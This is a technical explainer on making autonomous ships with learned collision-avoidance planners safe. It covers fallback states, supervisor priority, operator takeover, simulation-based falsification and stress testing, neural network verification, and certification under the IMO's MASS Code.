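A ship can switch to its fallback controller without entering a fallback state. Under chapter 8 of the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its operational design domain (ODD). If one system leaves its ODD but the ship as a whole can continue within its operational envelope (OE), the ship is only in a degraded state.

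Suppose fog takes the learned planner outside its ODD, and the ship's OE allows it to continue at 6 knots under a conventional planner with radar. The ship switches planners, slows down and continues its voyage in a degraded state. If the radar then fails, the ship can no longer stay within its OE and must enter a fallback state.

Under the code, designers should define each fallback state in advance, including how the ship enters and leaves it, and should be able to test the whole procedure. A risk assessment should show that the state keeps the situation from getting worse. Depending on that assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. If it cannot reach or stay in any of them, it activates a contingency plan.

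The code also calls for independent layers of protection and for designers to consider events that affect several systems at once. A fallback controller that reads the planner's faulty track list would therefore be a poor choice, even if its own software were perfect. The code's wording is not entirely consistent, since chapter 9 uses "fallback state" for operation at a reduced performance level, which sounds more like the degraded state of chapter 8. A designer should follow the definitions, because the two states lead to different alerts and procedures.

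### Why stopping is not always safe

For road vehicles, the usual fallback is to stop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the standard definition of a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition". Stopping may not be safe even on a road, and *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes a minimal risk condition as only the state with the least risk in the current situation.

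When a ship stops its engines, wind and current carry it sideways, possibly onto a reef, and the rudder has little effect without water flowing past it. In a channel, the ship may block others that cannot stop or turn in time. Under the COLREGs, a drifting ship with working engines still counts as under way, so it keeps its duty to give way to other vessels.

| Fallback | Where it works | Where it fails |
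|---|---|---|
| Holding position with thrusters | Away from traffic, in moderate wind and current | In a busy channel; without power, a reliable position or suitable thrusters |
| Slowing down | In channels and traffic, while sensors and steering work | When the ship becomes too slow to steer; when a ship close behind cannot slow down |
| Following a pre-checked escape route | When the planner has failed but steering and positioning work | When traffic has moved into the route since the last check |
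| Anchoring | In shallow water with a suitable seabed, even after a loss of propulsion | In deep water, at speed, over cables, or in a fairway |
| Remote takeover | When the situation needs human judgment and leaves time for it | When the link fails or the danger is seconds away |

Slowing down is often the best first response because it gives the ship more time and keeps other options open. In the narrow-channel encounter, it also lets the ship pass safely behind the ferry. But slowing down doesn't steer the ship away from a shoal ahead, so the fallback controller also needs an escape route. The supervisor could check a new route against current traffic and store it every few seconds, much as Black-Box Simplex stores its last safe sequence. The route might lead to wider water where the ship can hold its position.

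Anchoring is the main protection against drifting ashore after a loss of power. Under the code, the ship should be able to drop anchor automatically or by remote command in a fallback state. The form for the ship's official record has a space for the order in which the ship would use its fallback states, including variations for each phase of the voyage. A sensible order for the channel might be to slow down, follow the escape route and then hold position, or anchor if propulsion fails.

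### Which component has priority

Suppose the planner proposes a turn to starboard, the risk model rejects it, and the safety layer finds nothing wrong over the next 25 seconds. The rejection should stand, because the risk model predicts further ahead than the safety layer. Any check should be able to reject a route on its own, but the route check and the risk model should not steer. If they reject every route until the deadline, the supervisor hands control to the fallback controller.

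While the planner is in control, the safety layer may change any of its commands. It is less clear whether the layer should also be able to change the fallback controller's commands, because a Simplex proof assumes that those reach the rudder and engine unchanged. If they pass through the safety layer, it could block the turn the proof relies on, perhaps because the track that caused the switch to the fallback controller is false. Designers should either verify the fallback controller and safety layer together or let the controller bypass the layer.

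The operator's commands take priority over the planner's. Under the code, people should be able to override the navigation system immediately, with controls that are simple and independent of the systems they override. The safety layer can therefore warn an operator about a dangerous command but should not refuse it. For example, an operator might run the ship onto a sandbank on purpose to avoid hitting a ferry.

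### When the planner may return

If the supervisor used the same limit for switching to the fallback controller and for switching back to the planner, control could pass between them every few seconds. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) warns that the two controllers can interfere with each other and keep the system from making progress. The planner might head for a gap, lose control to the fallback controller, regain it after the ship turns away, and head for the gap again. Other crews would see a series of small course changes, which Rule 8 of the COLREGs warns against.

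The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control to the planner stricter than the condition for taking it away. In the rover study, at full speed, the network lost control if its next move would leave the nearest obstacle within about 0.41 metres, and regained it only when that distance reached 0.81 metres. Phan and colleagues also propose simulating the network for a period and returning control only if no new switch would occur. For the ship near the shoal, which switches at 350 metres, a return limit of 650 metres would give the planner at least a minute in control even if it turned straight back towards the shoal.

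Distance alone is not enough to return control to the planner if it lost control for another reason. *Automated vehicles* cites a European rule that a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause has gone. A ship should meet the same requirement and also finish its current encounter first, so that the handover does not interrupt a manoeuvre that another crew is watching. Until then, the planner can run in shadow mode while the usual checks assess its proposals.

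If the planner misses a single deadline, the supervisor might return control to it automatically after a few minutes of normal operation. After an unfamiliar input, returning control should probably require the operator's approval, because the detector may have stopped raising an alarm only because the ship turned its camera away from the hazard. If the supervisor has to switch away from the planner two or three times in an hour, it should not return control until somebody has found the reason.

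### How much time an operator needs

The code says that operators should have "ample time" to understand the situation and take control, but it gives no number. Christensen and colleagues cite three studies on takeover time. In the first, takeovers went differently with 20 seconds than with 60, and operators did worse supervising three vessels than one. Early experiments with inland vessels suggest that a takeover can take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. A survey about conventional merchant ships suggests several minutes, partly because the officer may have to walk to the controls.

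At 5 metres per second, the ship near the shoal covers 900 metres in three minutes. If it waited that long for an operator before switching to its fallback controller, it would have to raise the alarm 1,250 metres from the shoal instead of 350. A narrow channel rarely has that much clear water. The fallback controller should therefore act first, and the operator should take over once the ship is out of immediate danger.

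Christensen and colleagues designed their system for this interval. After an alert, the vision-language model picks one cautious manoeuvre from a short list of paths over open water, or orders the vessel to hold its position. It cannot change the voyage plan, and the operator can override it with a joystick at any time. In scenes with a fire, its choices kept the vessel farther away than rules based only on geometry did. In a harbour trial, the whole sequence worked on a real vessel, from alert to manoeuvre to handover, but the trial involved only one vessel. At 5 metres per second, a vessel travels 50 metres during a 10-second wait for the model's answer, so a faster controller still has to handle ships at close range.

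The handover can also go wrong. Under the IMO's code, only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, both locations should show which one has control, and the ship should never be without a controller during the transfer. If the link fails, the ship may have to enter a fallback state by itself, so remote takeover cannot be the only fallback.

An operator with several ships may also receive several alerts at once, since fog or a failed satellite link can affect a whole fleet. If three ships send alerts together and each needs three minutes of attention, the last one waits six minutes, and its fallback state has to remain safe for at least that long.

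## How is the combined system tested before it sails?

Engineers test autonomous ships mostly in simulation, where they can run thousands of encounters, count the collisions and repeat any run that goes wrong. Components that pass their own tests can still fail when combined, so the tests have to cover the whole system as well as its parts.

### What a clean record can show

If a system fails in a share $p$ of encounters, its chance of getting through $n$ independent encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

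$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 clean encounters, this gives the 3% mentioned earlier. Showing that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters if all are clean, or about 47,000 if one ends in a collision.

A simulator can run 30,000 encounters. At 20 minutes each, they would take 10,000 hours at sea, or nearly 14 months without a break. Engineers would also have to restart the count whenever they retrained the planner, because the new network may fail where the old one did not.

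Both figures assume that the test encounters are a random sample of what the ship will meet. Suppose one real encounter in 1,000 involves a tug towing a barge on a long line, and the planner always steers between the two. If the simulator contains no towed barges, 30,000 clean runs would seem to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is ten times that, and more runs would not reveal the mistake. The encounters must also be independent. A thousand repetitions of one crossing with different sensor noise are good evidence about that crossing but little evidence about traffic in general.

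Recorded traffic contains few dangerous encounters, which limits its use as a test sample. Krasowski and colleagues note that the 49 recorded encounters mentioned earlier came from about 30 gigabytes of data. Handling all 49 without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%. Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, consider it nearly impossible to cover enough situations with operating data alone. They think the problem is worse for shipping than for the car industry, because builders often tailor a ship and its equipment to one job. Few ships share the same system, so their records can't be pooled.

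Engineers can therefore count failures to compare two versions of a system and rule out high failure rates, but they have to search deliberately for rare failures.

### Scoring how close a run came to failure

A search program needs a measure of whether it is getting closer to a failure, and a record of collisions gives no guidance until the first collision happens. The robustness value of signal temporal logic (STL) provides this measure because it falls steadily as a run approaches a violation. The value for "A and B" is the lower of the values for A and B, and the value for "A or B" is the higher. "Always A" takes the lowest value of A over time, and "at some moment A" takes the highest.

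Suppose the own ship must turn at least 20 degrees to starboard at some moment and always stay at least 1,800 metres from the target ship. In one run it turns 26 degrees and comes within 1,920 metres. The margins are 6 degrees and 120 metres, which nobody can compare directly. Müller and colleagues convert such margins to seconds by dividing distances by the ship's top speed and angles by its top turning rate. With their limits of 15 metres per second and 0.86 degrees per second, three invented runs would score as follows:

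| Run | Largest turn | Smallest distance | Turn score | Distance score | Score of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26° | 1,920 m | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 22° | 1,860 m | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 22° | 1,770 m | 2.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

A pass-or-fail test would give the first two runs the same result. The scores show that the change between them brought the ship closer to a violation, so the program takes that change further and finds the third run. Engineers call this kind of search falsification.

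A ship satisfies a rule such as "if two ships meet, give way" whenever it meets no other ship, so a poorly designed search could test only scenarios without encounters. Müller and colleagues therefore use two scores, one for how far the ships are from an encounter and one for how well the own ship handles it. Their program first creates an encounter and then tries to make the own ship break the rule.

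The scores depend heavily on the formulas used to calculate them. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, scored two responses to a three-ship encounter on a scale from −1 to 1. One target ship approached head-on and another crossed from port, so the own ship had to turn for the first and hold its course for the second. A simple turn to starboard scored 0.86 on the head-on rule and −1 on the stand-on rule. Sailing a full circle before turning to starboard scored above zero on every rule. It scored 1 on the stand-on rule, although a ship sailing in a circle is not holding its course and an experienced officer might have marked it lower. It probably scored so well because the formula lets a stand-on ship manoeuvre once the other ship is close enough, here about seven minutes from the closest point of approach.

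The time allowed for a manoeuvre can also affect measured compliance. The simulated tanker in the study by Krasowski and colleagues obeyed the formal crossing rule in 89% of its encounters with another rule-following ship. When they allowed it 15 seconds more to manoeuvre, compliance rose to 98%. Testers should check whether the time limit suits the ship before attributing a violation to the planner.

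It also helps if different people write the test formulas and the training formulas. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the formal rules by Krasowski and Althoff may reassign the ships' duties partway through an encounter, whereas under Rule 13 an overtaking ship keeps that role until it is past and clear. A planner that learned this mistake from those rules would still pass a test based on them.

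### Training on the failures

Müller and colleagues use the failures they find to train the policy further with reinforcement learning. Each scenario puts two power-driven ships on the open sea for 20 minutes. In every round of training, the program draws 16 starting situations and tries up to 320 versions of the other ship's movements in each, looking for one that makes the current policy break a give-way rule. The results go into a pool of 1,024 scenarios, where new ones replace the oldest, and the policy trains on random draws from the pool. As training corrects one mistake, the search finds others.

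One study tried three search algorithms and compared the resulting policies with one trained on random traffic, repeating each training run ten times. One test used 10,000 random scenarios, and another used 10,000 from the adversarial pools.

| Test | Measure | Ordinary training | Training on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Goals reached | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| Random | Scenarios with a give-way encounter | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
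| Random | Compliance in those encounters | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Random | Compliance in all scenarios | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Adversarial | Compliance in give-way encounters | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |
| Adversarial | Compliance in all scenarios | 57.6% | 86.7–86.8% |

In random traffic, the benefit is smaller than it appears from the compliance rates. The policies trained on failures handled encounters better but also got into more of them, so the share of scenarios with a violation fell only from 4.3% to about 3.5%. The large improvement is in the adversarial scenarios, but those came from the pools used to train the new policies. A search method that none of the policies had trained against would have been a fairer test.

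The new policies also reached far fewer goals. The 20-minute time limit may partly explain this. The goal is about 10 kilometres away, which takes 17 minutes at the upper end of the preferred speed range, so a wide detour leaves little time to arrive. Even so, a ship operator would not accept a planner that arrives less than half the time.

Even the best of these policies broke a rule in more than a quarter of the adversarial encounters. Müller and colleagues recommend adding a safeguard, such as an action mask, before deployment. If a search method has supplied training data, finding no violations with that same method is weaker evidence of safety, so testers should keep at least one search method out of training.

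### Stress-testing a ferry

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, whereas falsification accepts any failure, however unlikely. Its developers first used adaptive stress testing on an aircraft collision avoidance system. Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel applied it to the passenger ferry milliAmpere 2 in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*. The ferry carried about 1,500 people across a canal in Trondheim during a three-week trial in 2022.

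The ferry's planner, which is not learned, follows a fixed line and avoids traffic only by changing speed, up to 1.2 metres per second. The learning agent in this study controls the speed and heading of other boats and the errors in the ferry's estimates of their positions. At each step, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, so less likely disturbances are penalised more. Two disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each lower the reward as much as one with a probability of 0.01. A collision earns a large bonus, and a run without a collision ends with a penalty equal to the remaining distance. The agent therefore learns to cause collisions using the most likely disturbances it can find.

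Vatle and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations with each of two versions. In the "gray-box" version, the agent received the positions of all vessels and chose the disturbances directly, and 4,493 runs (9.0%) ended in failure. In the "black-box" version, it chose only the seed for the simulator's random numbers, and 4,035 runs (8.1%) failed. The small difference suggests that an outside tester could search a supplier's simulator almost as effectively without access to its inner workings. The study did not compare either version with a purely random search, so it is unclear how much the learning contributed.

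Both percentages come from runs in which the agent was trying to cause collisions, so they are not accident rates. A run counted as a collision when the ferry entered a zone reaching 22.5 to 32.5 metres from the other boat's position, which allows for the size of both vessels and a safety margin. At first, most of the failures were boats ramming a stationary ferry, so the researchers then counted only collisions in which the ferry was moving. That is reasonable for judging this planner, but it would also exclude collisions caused by the ferry stopping in a bad place.

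Many of the remaining failures still relied on odd behaviour. In one, a boat doing 4.6 metres per second turned sharply towards the ferry seven seconds before the collision, and the ferry, which can only speed up or slow down, could do little about it. In a more instructive failure, the ferry was trying to pass behind a boat when the boat turned and blocked the way. They collided at 55.6 seconds, but the ferry updates its tracks only every four seconds and had last done so at 52 seconds. An engineer could replay the run with faster updates to see whether the delay caused the collision.

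### Mapping where the system falls short

A list of failures doesn't show which conditions are safe. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022), by Torben and others, describes a way to estimate robustness scores for unsimulated conditions using a Gaussian process, a statistical model based on the assumption that similar conditions give similar scores. For each untested condition, the model gives an expected score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which grows with distance from the tested conditions.

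Suppose a planner scores 6 when the target ship travels at 5 metres per second and 2 when it travels at 9. Suppose also that the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, and that the length scale, which sets how quickly scores can change with the target ship's speed, is 2 metres per second.

| Target speed | Expected score $\mu$ | Uncertainty $\sigma$ | Pessimistic estimate $\mu - 2\sigma$ |
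|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s | 4.3 | 3.0 | −1.7 |
| 10 m/s | 1.3 | 2.3 | −3.3 |

The program should simulate 10 metres per second next because, although the model is more certain there than at 7, a failure is more plausible. After enough runs, the map shows where the system probably meets the requirement ($\mu - 2\sigma$ is above zero), where it probably doesn't ($\mu + 2\sigma$ is below zero), and where more tests are needed (everywhere else). If the planner failed against targets faster than 9 metres per second, its designers could improve it or exclude such traffic from its operational design domain.

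The weak point is the assumption that the score changes smoothly as conditions change. A planner that passes ahead of a ship in one run may pass behind it when that ship is slightly faster, and the score jumps. A narrow band of failures between two tested speeds can therefore be missing from the map. Each extra condition, such as wind, visibility or a second ship, also multiplies the number of combinations that the runs have to cover.

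Johansen and colleagues used temporal logic and Gaussian processes to verify their risk-based control system against safety and performance requirements. They then compared it with a crewed ship, using data from two coastal routes, and found that the controller chose similar speeds and manoeuvres. This suggests that it behaves sensibly on an ordinary voyage, but it is weaker evidence about emergencies, which two routes are unlikely to include. Although the controller is not learned, the verification method needs only the test conditions and the scores, so it would also work on a neural network.

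### Turning a hazard analysis into tests

All these searches vary only what somebody has told them to vary. A program that changes the speed and heading of other ships will never discover that the chart is out of date. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can supply the missing scenarios, and Rokseth, Haugen and Utne, in *Safety Verification for Autonomous Ships*, turn them into tests in four steps:

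1. Carry out the STPA and derive the safety requirements.
2. Pick a loss scenario and name the variables that would reveal it, the aim of the test and the criterion for passing.
3. Choose the means of checking, such as a document review, a simulation or a sea trial.
4. Write down the set-up, the procedure and, where possible, a more exact criterion.

The example is a program that checks whether the ship could still keep its distance from obstacles if the worst single failure happened now, such as the loss of half its electrical supply. The analysis found 28 scenarios that might lead the program to wrongly approve a route. In one of them, the program underestimates how much thrust the failure would take away. The test for this scenario compares the estimated loss of thrust with the actual loss, and the program passes if its estimate is never smaller than the actual loss.

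First, an expert reads the documentation for causes that the designers overlooked. A detailed simulator then runs every candidate failure with as many machinery settings as possible. Finally, the ship sails in a straight line at constant speed while the testers trigger a failure and record the maximum output of each remaining thruster. They repeat the failure in the simulator and compare the results, so the trial tests the simulator as well as the ship. Rokseth and colleagues advise planning the trial early, because a way to trigger failures is much easier to design into a ship than to add later.

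In *Integration Test Procedures for a Collision Avoidance Decision Support System Using STPA*, Dugan, Skjetne and colleagues apply a similar method to software that advises the officer of a 56-metre training ship on evasive turns. The software limits the rudder angle so that a hard turn cannot capsize the ship. In one scenario, the officer has overestimated the ship's stability, so the limit is too high. In another, the waves are higher than forecast. The proposed performance test varies the ratio of estimated to actual stability and repeats the runs at different speeds, sea states and time delays. It measures the error in the rudder limit, which the designers can use to work out a safety margin.

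The same steps work for a learned planner. One danger is that it returns to its track before the other ship is past and clear. The variables are the other ship's bearing when the own ship turns back and the closest distance afterwards. The planner passes if the turn never creates a new encounter. Testers would vary both ships' speeds in simulation, focusing on cases where the other ship is slow, and then repeat a few of the worst cases at sea with a cooperating vessel.

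### Setting requirements for the sensors

Testers can also use a simulator to work out how accurate the ship's sensors have to be. Løvoll and colleagues added random errors to the position of a target ship, ran 1,000 simulations at each error level and recorded how far apart the ships passed. The planner, a simplified scenario-based model predictive controller with no learned part, steered a model of a ferry.

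In a crossing encounter, the average passing distance fell from 358 metres with perfect data to about 330 metres once the standard deviation of the error reached 8 metres. In a head-on encounter, it fell from 374 to about 365 metres at errors above 15 metres. The number of course changes larger than 10 degrees also rose as the error grew. A sensor requirement based on the head-on encounter alone would therefore be too lenient for crossings.

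The test also exposed a fault in the planner. Even with perfect data, the planner made about seven such course changes in the crossing, where one clear turn might have been enough.

A requirement should be based on the closest passes among the 1,000 runs rather than on the average passing distance, which fell by only 28 metres, because the closest passes are the ones that become collisions. The simulated errors were simple and not based on measurements from real sensors, and the simulated sea was open and calm. Løvoll and colleagues acknowledge these limits and want to add realistic trackers and typical sensor failures. For a ship with a learned planner, the most important addition would be targets that disappear from the track list, since a limit on position error does not cover a ship missing from that list.

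### Breaking the layers on purpose

When several components protect the ship, a test of the whole system may produce no collisions and therefore not show how much each component contributes. Injecting faults or switching off components makes failures common enough to study.

The tester injects a fault by corrupting a signal or disabling a component during a run. The table lists some faults worth injecting into a ship with the components described earlier.

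| Fault | Acceptable response | Failed test |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a target ship from the shared track list | A comparison with raw radar or another sensor reveals the gap | Every component reports normal operation |
| Freeze all tracks for five seconds | The supervisor detects old data and slows the ship | The safety layer treats the old positions as current |
| Make the real ship turn 30% more widely than its model | The supervisor detects the growing error in predicted motion | The ship loses its clearance without an alert |
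| Stop the planner's computer | A timer hands control to the fallback controller | The ship continues on the last command |
| Reject every route | The supervisor hands over before its deadline | The planner proposes routes until the ship runs out of room |
| Cut the radio link during a handover | One controller keeps command throughout | Two controllers command the ship, or none does |

When components share a data source, testers should inject the fault at that source. If they delete a ship only from the planner's input, the safety layer will still detect it and prevent a collision, so the test won't show what happens when the ship is missing from both inputs.

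Testers can measure what each layer contributes by switching the layers off in turn. Suppose the planner alone collides in 200 of 10,000 simulated encounters. The tester repeats all 10,000 with the safety layer on, using the same traffic and random numbers. The layer prevents 190 of the collisions but causes five new ones, perhaps by steering away from a shoal and into a ferry's path, so the combined system collides in 15 runs. Repeating only the 200 runs that ended in collisions would have missed the five new ones. Multiplying the planner's 2% collision rate by the safety layer's failure rate from another test would also be wrong, because the encounters in which the planner fails may be the hardest ones for the layer too.

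The online risk model, safety layer and fallback controller can each be switched on or off, which gives eight combinations, few enough to test in a simulator. The run with all three off shows whether a learned planner has come to depend on them, as one of Vaaler's planners did.

Timing needs its own tests. A planner with an average computing time of 10 milliseconds can still miss deadlines. If it decides ten times a second and misses one deadline in 10,000, it will miss one about every 17 minutes. Testers should record the slowest decisions on the ship's own computer, in heavy traffic and with every other program running. They can then add artificial delay until the fallback controller takes over too late to avoid an obstacle. The system's timing margin is the longest added delay at which it still avoids the obstacle.

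### How realistic is the traffic?

Whether a ship looks safe in testing depends on how the other ships behave. No ships collided when every vessel used the rule-following model by Krasowski and colleagues. But in 2,000 critical encounters where the other ship followed a fixed track, a container ship using the model collided in 2.8% of runs and a tanker in 4.1%. In every collision, the ship using the model was the stand-on vessel. It held its course as the rules require, the other ship never gave way, and the model has no emergency manoeuvre.

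Real traffic lies somewhere between those extremes. Ships on fixed tracks make a planner look worse than it is, because a real crew would often have turned, while traffic that always obeys the rules makes it look better than it is. If one ship in 20 failed to react, the container ship's collision rate in such encounters would be about 0.14%, but nobody has a reliable figure for that share, and it probably differs between a shipping lane and a harbour full of pleasure boats. Reporting results separately for traffic that gives way, gives way late, doesn't react, or turns the wrong way is more honest than giving a single average, which hides the assumed mix of these behaviours.

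Recorded tracks aren't a sufficient test either, because the recorded crew cannot respond to the new planner. They also omit encounters that a crew avoided an hour earlier by choosing another route.

Reactive traffic models still cover few of the situations found at sea. The one by Krasowski and colleagues, for example, has no sailing boats, fishing vessels or narrow channels. A learned planner trained and tested with the same reactive model may also learn to exploit the simulated ships' cooperative behaviour, for example by relying on a ship to give way. At least some of the test traffic should therefore come from a different model.

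### From the simulator to the sea

Most of these studies use very simple ship models. Müller and colleagues' model always moves in the direction it points, so it never drifts sideways in a turn or a crosswind. Krasowski and colleagues use a similar model. Even without wind or waves, in traffic that followed the rules, their tanker strayed an average of 62 metres from its planned path, compared with 4.5 metres for their container ship. The planned paths had corners that a tanker cannot follow.

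Simple models are useful because they are fast enough for a search that needs thousands of runs. Løvoll and colleagues argue that the only workable approach is to combine simulators of different levels of detail with trials at sea. It would be sensible to search for failures in a fast simulator, repeat the worst cases in a detailed one and then test a selection of them at sea. This rules out failures that exist only in the simple model, but it doesn't reveal failures that the simple model cannot produce, such as a gust pushing the bow around during a slow turn. The detailed simulator therefore needs its own search, even if it is slow.

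Sea trials test the system in a few encounters, too few for statistics, and measure how wrong the simulator is, which affects every simulated result. If the simulator gives a turning radius of 200 metres and the loaded ship needs 230, the engineers have to correct the model and repeat the tests that depended on it. If the radius varies between 200 and 260 metres with load and wind, the tests should cover that whole range. Testers should take the range from measurements of the ship, because the range used for domain randomization in training may be wrong.

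Sensors are probably harder to simulate than hulls. A turning trial takes minutes and gives a clear measurement of how a hull handles. Fog, spray, sun glare and radar echoes from a wet quay occur in many combinations, and any of them may affect the planner by causing a false or missing track. Engineers can record raw sensor data on crewed voyages and replay them to the perception system to test detection in real conditions. The replay stops being realistic once the planner steers a different course from the recorded one, because the sensors would have collected different data.

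### What can be proved about the network

Each test checks one combination of input values. The policy by Müller and colleagues has 11 inputs, so trying ten values of each in every combination would take 100 billion runs. Formal verification of a neural network instead proves that a statement holds for every combination within a range.

One method passes whole ranges of numbers through the network. Take a toy network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, that orders a turn to starboard in degrees:

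$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2a - b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, a + b - 1), \qquad \text{turn} = 20h_1 - 10h_2$$

Suppose $a$ lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and $b$ between 0.2 and 0.4. Then $h_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1.4, and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.2. The turn is therefore at least $20 \times 0.8 - 10 \times 0.2 = 14$ degrees for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range. The true minimum is 16 degrees, because $h_1$ is never at its lowest when $h_2$ is at its highest. So the method could not prove that the turn is always at least 15 degrees, although it is. Splitting the input range into smaller pieces, or using an exact solver, would close this gap but require more computation, and the amount required can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

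For a ship's planner, such a proof could show that the network never orders a turn to port when a single target is nearly head-on and within a given distance. It could also show that a small error in the target's position never changes the order from starboard to port. When an attempted proof fails, it often produces an input on which the network goes wrong. Engineers can add that input to their tests.

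Safety over a whole encounter is much harder to prove. Each order from the network moves the ship, which changes the next input, and the ranges widen with each of the hundreds of decisions in an encounter. The proof also has to include a model of the ship and limits on what the target may do, and a mistake in either carries over into the proof. Memory adds to the difficulty. The policy by Müller and colleagues has a recurrent layer that carries information from earlier steps, so the same 11 inputs can lead to different orders.

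The statement to be proved must also be written in terms of the network's inputs. "Never turn towards a ship" becomes "never turn towards a ship on the track list", so a proof about the planner doesn't cover a ship that perception has missed. It is also impossible to prove that a planner obeys rules that contradict each other. Müller and colleagues note that it is difficult to show that a set of traffic rules can always be satisfied, even for a ship with very simple motion.

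It is usually more practical to prove properties of the component that checks the network, as with action masks and the Simplex architecture, than of the network itself. A proof about the network's weights no longer applies once the weights change. But even a proof about the checking component relies on assumptions about the ship model, the tracks and the computing time, which engineers can check only by testing.

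## What must be shown before such a ship may sail?

Test results and proofs go to the flag state, the country that registers the ship and decides whether it may sail. Until 2026, there was no international code for autonomous ships, so flag states relied on MSC.1/Circ.1455, an International Maritime Organization circular on approving designs that the ordinary rules don't cover. The European Maritime Safety Agency warned that flag states might interpret the circular's procedure differently and so accept different levels of safety.

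### The IMO's code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the IMO adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code, with resolution MSC.595(111). The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, and its provisions use the word "should". According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a working group was due to start planning an experience-building phase in December 2026. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032.

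The IMO's code applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea. It excludes warships, high-speed cargo craft and government ships in non-commercial service. The resolution also invites governments to apply the code, as far as practicable, to ships of less than 500 gross tonnage. The code does not cover passenger vessels, so it would not apply to the Trondheim ferry milliAmpere 2 or the harbour bus by Dittmann and Blanke. It can apply to a cargo ship with a full crew if software performs even one function, such as collision avoidance.

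### From first design to certificate

The approval process has five steps, which may overlap:

1. **Preliminary design development.** The applicant describes the ship and its intended use in a concept of operations. A first risk assessment and a draft list of requirements go with it.
2. **Preliminary design approval.** The applicant submits a full risk assessment, a division of tasks between people and software, a list of rules from which the ship deviates, and a test plan. The plan should cover wrong and unexpected inputs, including their order and timing.
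3. **Testing.** The applicant carries out the plan and reports the results. Simulation may come first but should not replace full-scale tests.
4. **Final approval.** The applicant links the evidence to each requirement and explains why the ship is equivalent to a conventional one.
5. **Operation.** The ship sails under any conditions that the flag state has set, with regular surveys.

A successful applicant receives a safety certificate from the flag state or from an organisation it recognises, usually a classification society.

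The benchmark is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". The code does not quantify that level, so the applicant and the flag state have to agree on criteria. Suppose they choose fatal collisions and groundings, and conventional ships in the area have one per 5 million hours under way (an invented figure). A ship that sails 5,000 hours a year would average one every 1,000 years. Showing directly, at 95% confidence, that the new ship does no worse would take 15 million hours without such an accident, or 3,000 years for one ship. The flag state therefore has to judge an argument built from smaller claims that engineers can test.

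Under paragraph 7.9 of the code, protection should consist mainly of independent mitigation layers, and their number should be proportional to the risk. A mitigation layer is a measure that keeps an unsafe condition from leading to a loss. The code gives no formula for the number of layers and no method for establishing that they are independent.

### Sea trials and retraining

A learned planner needs experience at sea before anyone can certify it, but a ship without a certificate cannot sail to collect that experience. The IMO's code solves this with provisional certificates. The flag state can issue one before the full-scale test, once the individual systems have passed their tests and the state has accepted any simulation results. The certificate limits the trial to a set period and area. During the trial, the ship should have extra safeguards, such as a different operating mode from the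 final one. For example, an officer on the bridge could steer while the planner runs in shadow mode, and engineers could count how often its commands would have been dangerous.

Retraining the planner can reopen the approval. The code calls for an additional survey after major modifications, which may include software updates that affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. A cautious flag state would probably treat new network weights as a major modification, because they can alter the ship's behaviour in any encounter even if the program itself is unchanged. The concept of operations also needs re-evaluation after software changes. If the concept changes, the applicant has to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment, and the flag state may decide how much work that involves.

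Learning during a voyage, as in the rover study by Phan and colleagues, is very hard to certify. A more practical arrangement is to freeze the network, collect difficult encounters from the whole fleet, retrain ashore, and submit a new version perhaps once a year. The applicant and the flag state could agree in advance on a fixed set of tests for each version. If the safety case keeps the claims about the planner separate from those about the safety layer, much of the evidence for the layer can be reused. The tests of the combined system must be repeated, because a new planner may bring the ship into situations that the layer has never faced.

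### Provisions that a learned planner finds hard to meet

Chapter 10 of the IMO's code calls for software that is explainable "for all decision-making processes". Read strictly, this means somebody must be able to explain why the network chose a particular turn, which nobody can yet do reliably. But the code also describes a more modest purpose, that the relevant personnel should understand the technology and how its makers developed it, and that an auditor should be able to trace the data and the design procedure. Good records of the simulator, the reward and the tests could meet that standard. The components around the planner also help, since a route check can report that the water along a route is too shallow even if nobody knows why the planner proposed it.

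Under the same chapter, software should perform consistently in a variety of circumstances and be tested for this throughout its life, but the chapter sets no pass mark. A learned planner may take its ship ahead of another vessel in one run and behind it in a slightly different one. If both manoeuvres are safe, the flag state would have to decide whether that counts as inconsistent.

Operators should also be able to check the system's behaviour at any time. This is difficult with a planner that outputs one heading a second, because the operator cannot see the manoeuvre each heading belongs to. The ship could display a simulated track for the next two minutes, but the track would be wrong whenever another ship moved unexpectedly.

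Chapter 9 adds that the ship should store enough data to reconstruct its automated decisions, and keep it for at least 30 days. For a learned planner, that means recording the version of the weights, every input and, if the network has a memory, the memory's contents.

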